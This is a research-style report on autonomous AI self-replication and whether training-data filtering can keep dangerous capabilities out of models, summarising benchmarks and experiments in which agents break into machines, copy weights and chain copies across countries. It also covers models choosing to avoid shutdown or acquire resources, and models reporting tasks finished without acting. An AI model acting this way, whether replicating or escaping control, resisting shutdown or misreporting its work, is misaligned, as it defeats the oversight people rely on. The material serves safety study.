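# Autonomous replication and agentic capability: can these hazards be filtered out of AI models?

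## What are autonomous replication and agentic capability, and what would it mean to filter them?

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself on other computers and keep them running without human help. It depends on a broader skill, agentic capability, which is the ability to use software tools over many steps to reach a goal. Replication worries researchers mainly because a system that has spread to many machines can't be shut down from one place. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model running on thousands of smart ovens and cheap television boxes, where closing a data centre would not stop it.

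Developers already have ways of keeping some dangerous abilities out of a model. They can delete texts about growing pathogens from the training data, or train the model to decline questions on the subject. It is less clear that either method could work on replication, because copying a program to a new computer and keeping it running is a routine part of system administration.

### Weights, harnesses and agents

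A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with a copy of the file and strong enough hardware can run the model, which engineers call inference. If anyone can download the file, the model is open-weight. On its own, a running model only produces text in reply to text. A harness is software that turns some of that text into action. It gives the model a goal, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to the model and keeps notes between steps. The model and harness together make an agent. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes agents as models that are connected to tools and act on their own over many steps.

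Suppose a small theatre wants a web page where customers can book seats, and gives the job to an agent. The model writes the code, rents a server through the theatre's cloud account, copies the code across and tries to start it. This fails because the server has the wrong version of a software package. The harness passes the error message to the model, which installs the right version and tries again. Then the agent loads the page from outside to check that it works, and writes a script that restarts the service whenever the server reboots.

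If the booking page is replaced with the agent's own weights and harness, the files are much bigger and the server needs a better chip, but the tasks are nearly the same. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the copying half of its experiment into four milestones: find the weights on the first machine, move them to the second, start an inference server there, and get an answer out of the new copy. These are all installation tasks, but the agent first had to break into the second machine, which was the other half of the experiment.

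Definitions of a "copy" vary slightly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in. Air and colleagues count the weights, the harness and the prompt (the instructions that start the agent). The definition matters for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers, because agents built on them can't access their own weights. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, they had the agents install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. This measures the skill well enough, but the second machine ends up running a different model from the one that did the work.

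### The 2023 test target

The concept dates from July 2023, when ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR, proposed testing them for "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) used the term for a cluster of abilities that covered acquiring resources, making copies of oneself, and adapting to new challenges met "in the wild". The cluster did not include stealing one's own weights, so an agent could qualify even if somebody else had supplied them.

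According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), ARC Evals built twelve smaller tasks covering the main skills involved, rather than releasing an agent to see whether it would spread. The tasks included writing a simple language-model agent and writing a script that restarts the agent when its machine restarts.

*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post on the Alignment Forum by a member of the ARC Evals team writing in a personal capacity, tries to define how capable a system would have to be before the worry became serious. The system starts in an unmonitored data centre with a virtual machine, internet access, some money, and a copy of its own weights and harness. To pass, it must earn more than it spends, buy computing power with the surplus, install itself on the new machines, deal with whatever breaks, and end up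 with replicas that have roughly the resources it began with. It must also be plausibly able to withstand attempts to shut it down. The post deliberately makes the test easier in several respects, for instance by assuming that a system able to go from one copy to a few could go on to many.

Later definitions draw the boundary of replication differently. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks replication into obtaining the weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting there without coming back under human control. It therefore includes stealing the weights, whereas the forum post assumes the model is given them. *RepliBench* covers these four areas with 86 tasks in 20 families. Zhou and Freeman keep the 2023 name but define it as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control.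 They have in mind a worm, a program that spreads by breaking into other computers. Because a worm steals its computing power, it doesn't need to earn money. A claim that a model "can replicate" therefore means little unless we know what its testers gave it at the start.

### Abilities that come apart

Replication, self-exfiltration, resource acquisition and long-horizon autonomy can each happen alone, and the safeguards against them differ, though discussions of replication tend to conflate them. The worst scenarios combine them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, describes a hypothetical agent inside a laboratory that gets extra computing power through legitimate-looking requests, uses compromised credentials to send its weights to an outside cloud, and has several copies running before anyone tries to isolate it.

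Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights out of the place where its developer keeps them. It could be a single file transfer to a server where nobody runs the copy, so it does not always lead to replication. A model can also replicate without self-exfiltration. *Signals in the Noise* lists theft as another way a model can leave its developer's control, and the weights of an open-weight model are already public. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine.

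Resource acquisition means obtaining money, accounts or computing power. An agent that its owner has properly authorised can start taking resources that nobody granted it, without ever copying itself. An agent can also earn its resources legitimately. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that supports itself once its expected revenue covers the costs of inference, storage and access to a model through a company's interface. This agent pays the company to use the model but has no access to the weights, and the company can stop it by closing its account.

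Customers pay for long-horizon autonomy, the ability to finish tasks of many dependent steps without supervision. A coding agent that works for two days inside one company's systems has plenty of it but may neither copy itself nor acquire anything. Replication can require little of it. In tests by Air and colleagues, one chain of three successive copies took under three hours. The copies need long-horizon autonomy afterwards, to pay for their servers, survive software updates and avoid the people looking for them.

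### Being able to and being inclined to

Capability is what a system can do if it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do in practice. The 2023 report measured only capability, so when a model refused a task, the testers overrode the refusal. That was sensible, since a model can refuse a task it is fully able to do.

Counting refusals as failures changes the success rate a good deal. In one set of runs by Air and colleagues, a Qwen model refused 77 times out of 124 and produced nine working copies in the remaining 47 runs. Its success rate was 19% when it didn't refuse, which measures capability, and about 7% across all runs, which measures what happened when someone asked. A person choosing between improving refusals and improving security needs to know which rate is being reported.

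The role of propensity depends on who starts the replication. Air and colleagues distinguish people who deliberately release a self-copying agent from agents that replicate on their own initiative. When a person gives the order, the motive is theirs and the model's inclinations matter only because it might refuse, but those inclinations matter a great deal when nobody gives the order. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests a middle case, in which agents are assigned to keep a service responsive under changing load and are observed to see whether they replicate themselves to do it. Nobody orders a copy, but copying serves the assigned task, and running extra replicas of a busy service is standard engineering.

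An AI agent could replicate itself unasked without having anything like a survival instinct. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an agent might seize computing power inside an AI company because training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they find. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores motive, capability and evasion of monitoring separately and multiplies the three, so a low score on any one lowers the total. Across 13 models, capability alone did not explain the risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often in simulated scenarios, which the paper attributes to evasion of monitoring.

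### Where a developer can intervene

The earliest place to filter out a capability is the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers divide capabilities into a set to forget and a set to retain, use a classifier to label the training text, remove what belongs to the first set, train models on the rest and test them on both sets. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. A related method, unlearning, suppresses an ability that a model has already acquired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports some progress on such targeted methods but warns that they are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

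A developer can also shape trained behaviour, chiefly through refusals. The model keeps the ability and declines to use it.

Once the system is running, the developer can monitor what the agent does and use permissions to limit the files, networks and accounts it can use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes, among other measures, confining an agent's browsing tools and shell commands to approved internet addresses. Under such limits, the theatre's agent could reach only its cloud provider and a package library, and its spending could be capped. Finally, when releasing the model, the developer decides who may use it, for what, and whether anyone may download it. A downloaded model keeps the effects of filtering and its refusals, but not the developer's monitors and permissions.

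### The argument under test

The case against relying on filtering runs as follows:

1. Filtering and refusals need identifiable harmful content.
2. Replication uses only general competence.
3. So protection must come from limits on what systems can do and reach.

The claim about identifiable content fits data filtering well, because someone has to tell the classifier what to remove, but it fits refusals less well. A model might learn to decline an act because of its consequences, even when every command involved is innocent. A model that readily installs the theatre's booking page but reliably declines to install itself in the same way, even when the request arrives in pieces, would be evidence against the claim. So would a training method that weakened replication without anyone having to mark harmful text.

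The forum post's task list is good evidence for the claim about general competence. It includes fixing a broken software installation and building a client's booking website, a task based on an advertisement offering about $2,000. In the 2023 report, a version of a model tuned for general helpfulness also did better on the replication tasks. But the word "only" is too strong, because the same forum post lists phishing, malware and covering one's tracks, and the AI Security Institute's tests include forging an identity document. The literature on these skills is easier to recognise. The claim would be false if removing that literature left a model good at ordinary software work but unable to replicate by any route. It would survive in a slightly weaker form if the model rented its servers instead of breaking into them.

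The two premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because filters and limits on running systems could both fail. Agents that regularly slipped past monitors and permissions would count against the conclusion. So would trained dispositions that held up under pressure, since they would provide protection from inside the model. The hardest case is a capable model whose weights are already public, because whoever runs it decides what it is allowed to access.

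## Why does filtering training data work against some dangerous knowledge?

Filtering works because a language model can't recall a fact that never reached it in training. Most other safeguards leave the fact in place. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen still has that knowledge in its weights, and anyone who has those weights can try to bring it out by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on text they choose. Unlearning has the same weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that fine-tuning could undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. They tested whether a model would resist fine-tuning for longer if the material had been missing from the start.

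### Blocklist, classifier, retraining

The researchers targeted biology that might help someone build a weapon. As a stand-in for truly dangerous texts, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on subjects such as modifying viruses. The exam comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects, which the researchers used to work out what to filter out.

A large language model first built a blocklist by picking key terms out of the collection. There were about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a post on the blog of EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the work. A program then searched more than 400 million documents for those terms. Any document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training set, and 91.58% of the main training documents passed this way. Searching for words takes little compute, so only the rest needed checks that take more.

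A classifier did that checking, because a word list can't separate a paper on engineering a virus from a news story about an outbreak. The researchers trained a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text was to contain the unwanted material. They could then discard any text that scored above a set threshold. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the main language model.

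Finally, the researchers trained models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a richer mix with more instructional and specialist material. A baseline model had the same design and amount of training, but its data was unfiltered, so any difference between the models came from the data.

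For the first 500 billion tokens of the finished models' training, the researchers used the blocklist alone and discarded every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. They did the same in the last stage for a "strong filter" model, discarding 9.36% of the documents. For a "weak filter" model, they had the classifier review the flagged documents in that last stage, and the share discarded fell to 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged. Using the blocklist alone must have removed a good deal of harmless biology, yet the models' scores barely fell on tests of general knowledge and common sense. EleutherAI took this as a sign that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

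### How well the ignorance lasted

A model can score well on a multiple-choice exam without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

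The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered baseline's. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It stopped working after a little fine-tuning, even on Wikipedia text with no dangerous content. Fine-tuning on the same harmless text had no effect on the filtered models.

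This protection is weak in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. Someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the price of one such attack at about $50 of computing. But the attacker also needs the right documents, and producing the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000, so the protection is mostly against people who can't get those documents.

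Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering out data that anyone can get from public databases. They studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Models trained without viral proteins became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at the others, much as in *Deep Ignorance*. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

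Another result suggests that the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are a poor guide to filtering in general. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Only 0.10 million tokens of medical articles were needed to undo the effect. When they also pushed the model away from medical text at regular intervals during training, the figure rose to 2.09 million. They counted the effect as undone once the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. That is a different test from a virology exam, so the token counts aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer can't assume that filtering will be as hard to undo in one subject as in another.

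### Anthropic's weapons filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored every training document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and compared models trained from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the harmful-knowledge exam fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, reported as a 33% reduction relative to the random-guessing baseline.

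The two statements agree once we allow for guessing. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 25%, so only the points above 25 measure knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is 8.7 points above that baseline, and the filtered model scored 30.8%, which is 5.8 points above it. Since 5.8 / 8.7 is about 0.67, filtering removed about a third of the measured knowledge.

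This is a fair way to count, but the effect is small. The unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, so losing a third of that margin means fewer than three more wrong answers per hundred questions. More encouragingly, the filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or ordinary chemistry and biology.

### Cutting more finely

Both of these experiments accepted or rejected whole documents. But an otherwise harmless document can contain a dangerous paragraph, and models can learn from short fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some French from phrases scattered through them. The paper's method filters individual tokens instead. A classifier marks the medical tokens, and during training the model either learns nothing from predicting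 them or sees a blank placeholder in their place.

The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters this way. In the largest model, blanking out the tokens worsened performance on medical text as much as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for filtering whole documents. The token-filtered models scored around chance on a medical entrance exam and a licensing exam. They did slightly worse in biology but no worse in more distant subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

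A model can also learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. This was not obvious, since a model might need to know a subject to recognise questions about it. After the same refusal training, models with the medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. According to the paper, this is because such a model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But models filtered by whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

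Every filter lets some material through, and the model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to confine this knowledge to a small part of the network reserved for the unwanted subject. Training text labelled as covering that subject changes only the reserved part. The method switches that part off for text labelled safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which removes the knowledge they held.

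The first test used a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled, the finished model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. Most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text had gone into the part of the model reserved for Spanish, because the model already handled Spanish there.

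The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model, with biology as the subject to remove. With the new method, relearning biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million for a standard unlearning method. A strict filter that removed biology along with medicine, chemistry and environmental science also required 92 million, so the new method only matched strict filtering on this measure. However, the new method preserved more of the model's knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. It needed about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. The models tested were tiny by commercial standards.

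*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. A company could switch a module on for vetted users and off for everyone else. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off closely matched the effect of filtering. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects also widened with model size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge.

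### What makes knowledge filterable

The successes have several things in common, and the first is that the knowledge is precise. The mutations that let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals are documented findings that a model can't easily work out from school biology. The most direct evidence comes from the protein experiments. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some viral families out of the training data, the loss of performance stayed largely within those families, and training on the remaining viruses did not make up for it. If general competence could fill such gaps, filtering would fail however good the classifier was.

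Filtering also works because this knowledge sits in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues could discard everything their blocklist caught because the model could still learn to read, reason and answer questions about history from the other nine tenths of the data. If the hazardous facts had been spread evenly across ordinary web pages, the same method would have removed those general abilities too.

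Filtering also requires recognising those documents. This is fairly easy in specialist biology, whose vocabulary is rare elsewhere, but the labelling is less reliable than it looks. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples, so they generated some with a language model and compared several classifiers on them. The classifier that scored best needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it as a second check on documents that a lighter classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. This may be because real documents differed from the generated ones.

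Shilov and colleagues note that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer can accept that error rate when losing the wrongly removed documents does little harm, as in that experiment. It would be much harder to accept if those documents taught skills that customers pay for.

The last condition is that the knowledge is hard to rebuild, which depends on what people can get outside the model. The same filter can seriously hinder someone without access to specialist papers but barely slow someone who can download the missing data in an afternoon. The experiments mostly concerned facts about biology, medicine and weapons, so whether autonomous replication meets any of these conditions is a separate question.

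### When the information comes from outside

Filtering can keep a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still understand and use those facts when they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts and close to the unfiltered baseline with them.

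This matters most for agents, because an agent with a browser can fetch information that was filtered out of its model's training data. Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it too, so the model adds less to the danger than the result suggests. This argument is weaker for difficult science, where understanding a paper is often harder than finding it. A company that keeps its weights private can even benefit from the filtered model's ability to use retrieved information, by giving trusted customers a database of the sensitive material and everyone else the filtered model alone.

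### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has a poorer record against tendencies such as toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers mixed posts from the forum 4chan into the training data. Models trained with 10% toxic data produced more toxic text than models trained on clean data, but they responded better when the researchers steered both kinds of model away from toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues also found that models another team had trained on data filtered for harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks any better than unfiltered models.

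One explanation is that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect is true of propensities but not of knowledge. Being rude, or agreeing to help with a crime, requires no exact information, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any record of how people behave. A technical fact comes from a small set of documents, and without them the model doesn't learn it. This is a hypothesis to reconcile their results with other teams', and they did not run an experiment comparing the two directly.

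Later work suggests that the line is less sharp. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then described situations to the model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%, so removing text did weaken a tendency. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the data, brought the rate down to 9%. Choosing between two written options is weak evidence of what an agent would do, but the results favour a milder version of the hypothesis, in which developers change tendencies more by adding text than by removing it.

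### Skills are a third case

Agentic skill fits neither half of the hypothesis, because the ability to work out why a program won't start is more than a stock of facts and is not an inclination. O'Brien and colleagues did not test agentic skill. Their exam measures factual knowledge, and they note that real biological misuse might also require skilled use of tools. Their models were not trained to follow instructions and were not meant to work as agents.

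Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on academic papers about cybersecurity and measured how well the model predicted more such papers. That is little evidence of whether the model could break into a computer, so the module is not a clear counterexample. They also warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists attacking and defending computer systems as an example of such an overlap, and treats whether filtering can help as an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

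Researchers who studied token-level filtering point out that their classifier looks for text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove all text that makes a model better at medicine, some of which may never mention the subject. These two sets of text largely overlap for facts, but they may have little in common for a skill that a model builds up from many ordinary examples.

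## How close are current AI systems to copying themselves unaided?

In laboratory tests, AI agents can now complete every stage of copying themselves to another computer if someone tells them to and the computer is easy to get into. The main tests have not shown an agent doing this against ordinary defences, or keeping its copies running for long. Each test simplifies the job differently, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. In the easiest tests, the agent already has access to the machine that will hold the copy. In harder ones, it has to break in first, and the copy then has to do the same to the next machine.

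### Testing the parts separately

RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute introduced in April 2025, tests a wide range of the skills needed for self-replication but doesn't require an agent to complete the whole process. Its designers listed what an agent would need in order to replicate, then broke each requirement down until the tasks were small enough to test. In one task, the agent opens an account with a cloud provider and passes simulated email and text message checks. In another, it sets up copies of an agent across a network, and the testers check whether a copy can do the same. The tasks simulate payment companies and other outside services wherever possible.

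The institute tested seven leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The scoring is generous, because the model gets ten tries at each task and needs only one success. If the tries are independent, a model with a 7% chance per try has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93^10). Ten tries is a fair allowance for installing software, where a failure only wastes time, but less fair for theft or fraud, where the first failure may alert somebody.

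The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, renting a machine of the right size or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, which required a fake photograph and a matching fake document. Some tried to draw the identity card with a graphics library. The models also struggled to get past realistic protections around the weights and to set up an agent that would keep running. The institute expected later models to find the identity check easier, because image generators had already improved since the tests.

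If a model can't do one of the necessary parts of replication, it probably can't replicate, but passing every part would not prove that it can, because it would still have to combine them. Some of the failures are also weak evidence about what a model could do if it tried, because some models reported finishing tasks without having taken any action, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on.

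Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, and later figures from the institute (AISI) are much higher. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives success rates on its self-replication tests of 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. These tests are also simplified, and the 60% isn't directly comparable with the RepliBench scores. Over roughly the same period, the best models went from completing under 5% of software tasks that take a human expert an hour to over 40%. We'd expect this if replication depends mostly on general software skill, but the two trends rising together don't prove that it does. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

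### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

Two studies from Fudan University in China tested whether agents could carry out every step of copying themselves, but on machines they could already access. In the first, from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters made a running copy of itself in 50% of attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion did so in 90%. In the 2025 follow-up, a Qwen2.5 model with only 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts.

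The Fudan researchers concluded from the first study that AI had crossed a "red line". Several international statements on AI safety list self-replication as one of the few things that AI systems should never be able to do, and leading AI companies had treated it as one of the gravest risks. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique posted online a few weeks later, answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether to be concerned. It points out that the statistics have gaps, that the copies ran on a separate filesystem, and that both models were weaker than the best of the time. The models' weakness could make the result more alarming, since stronger models should find the job easier, but it could also mean that the job was easy.

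Much of the dispute depends on where the line for self-replication is drawn. If the line is a running copy made without human help, these models crossed it. But people drew the line because they were worried about losing control, and testers still control a copy on a machine that they own and can wipe. The experiments showed that moderately capable models could already install themselves, which was worth knowing in 2024, but they did not show whether such a model could get hold of a machine that nobody had given it.

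*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates the 2025 Fudan study as weakly plausible evidence that models can replicate autonomously, and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. These findings are compatible because the Fudan agents had to complete only a few connected steps under easy conditions, while RepliBench tested many separate skills, including ones the Fudan agents never needed. The review concludes that a substantial gap remains between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. Its assessment of replication rests on those two studies, both from 2025, and agents have since gone further.

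Other tests with open access found similar rates. *SOCK* (2025) gave eight leading models a set of replication tasks in a controlled command-line environment. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, or 65%. This average is hard to interpret because the benchmark counts both copying a file on one machine and copying to a neighbouring machine as replication, and *SOCK* describes the second as much harder and more relevant to the risk. The differences between models are more informative, since the best model's overall score was about seven times the worst's.

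*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents more realistic instructions. The agents worked on a cluster of machines that closely resembled a company's live systems, with real-looking manuals and logs, and were assigned ordinary tasks such as spreading the load on a busy service. Over half of the models tried to replicate themselves under the pressure of these tasks. This result is more about how inclined the models are to replicate than how skilled they are at it, since starting extra copies is routine on such a cluster.

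### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, added the step that the Fudan studies had left out. They gave an agent on one machine a single prompt telling it to break into a second machine, obtain login details there and set up a working copy of a model along with its harness. They ran more than 1,000 experiments and counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

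The researchers made the targets deliberately weak. Each was a web application they had written themselves, with a single common flaw that was easy to exploit. The targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders. Once inside the application, the agent could find login details for the whole machine, which are rarely stored there on real websites. The prompt also named the target, so the agent didn't have to look for one.

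Under these conditions, success rates rose quickly from one generation of models to the next. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded 6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 over seven months. The Claude and GPT agents were copying Qwen's weights rather than their own. Three of the four open-weight models in the study did copy themselves, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion parameters), succeeded in 33% of its runs.

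Where the runs failed is more informative. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, again excluding refusals.

| Model | Runs | Took control of target | Copied weights | Started the model | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

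Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to copy the weights across. Opus 4.5 usually copied them and started the model, but could rarely get it to answer. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of its 47 runs but never produced a working copy. So for the Claude models, all of the improvement from 6% to 81% came after the break-in, in moving large files and getting a model server to run. Any company running its own models pays people to do this work, and a developer would want its next model to be better at it. The weak targets exaggerate this pattern, because the break-in was so easy that the older models left no room for improvement at that step.

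The pattern was different for Qwen3.6-27B, which failed in 20 of its 48 runs before it had control of the target. Its final success rate was the same as GPT-5.4's, but the two models were tested differently, so they may not be equally good at replication. GPT-5.4 had to install a 122-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre chips, while Qwen3.6-27B had to install itself, which needs only one. Qwen3.6-27B also had a different harness, in which a fresh agent took over after the break-in so that the first one wouldn't fill its working memory.

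The rates probably understate what a determined person could get out of the same models. Air and colleagues didn't fine-tune any model for the job or adapt their prompts to particular open-weight models. Many late failures happened because the agent's working memory overflowed or a file transfer timed out, and better software around the model could fix both problems.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes one expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considers the trajectory, a rise from 6% to 81%, the new part of the study. This seems right. The 81% figure depends on the weak targets used and would have been different with other targets. But all the models attacked the same targets, so the rise reflects a real change in the models.

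### Copies that make copies

A worm needs copies that can copy themselves. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the machines that their agents had set up and used each as the starting point for an attack on a new target. Leaving out refusals, the Qwen model with 122 billion parameters produced a working copy in 19% of runs in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. If each copy had only one attempt, three successful rounds in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). In practice, a copy could try again on the same machine or another one.

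In most of those runs, the researchers' own software started each new round. They also ran a longer demonstration with no human intervention between rounds. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. Each target had a different flaw, and the prompt contained no information about the later ones. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

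The chain shows that a copy can be as capable as the original, as expected when the files are the same. It doesn't show that such a chain would grow outside the laboratory. Air and colleagues made each copy's next target reachable under the same name, so no copy had to search for one. A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of one in three, this takes more than three suitable targets per copy, and at 6% it takes about 17. Growth therefore depends at least as much on the supply of suitable machines as on the agent's skill.

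The supply of suitable machines is currently limited. A machine must be reachable from the internet, have a flaw the agent can exploit, and have a powerful enough graphics chip and enough free disk space. Only a small fraction of internet servers have such chips. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, though they did not test this. They expect finding them to become easier because capable models are getting smaller and more companies are installing the chips.

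### Television boxes and other cheap devices

A model that could run on household electronics would have far more machines available to it. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested this possibility at Anthropic in several separate experiments, which are easy to confuse with one another.

The first one tested whether a useful model could run on such devices. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the researchers used 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and have 4 gigabytes of memory. They set up the boxes themselves and split the model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, across them because no single box could hold it. The model worked, but at 0.39 tokens a second it would need about seven hours to write 10,000 tokens, and an agent can easily use that many on one difficult installation.

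Another experiment tested whether a small model could cope with unfamiliar hardware. Instructions that work on one computer often fail on another with a different chip or operating system. Ordinary malware carries fixed instructions, so its developers have to prepare it for each type of device. In the Anthropic tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They included a Mac, a PC with a gaming graphics card and a small circuit board for hobbyists, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the study.

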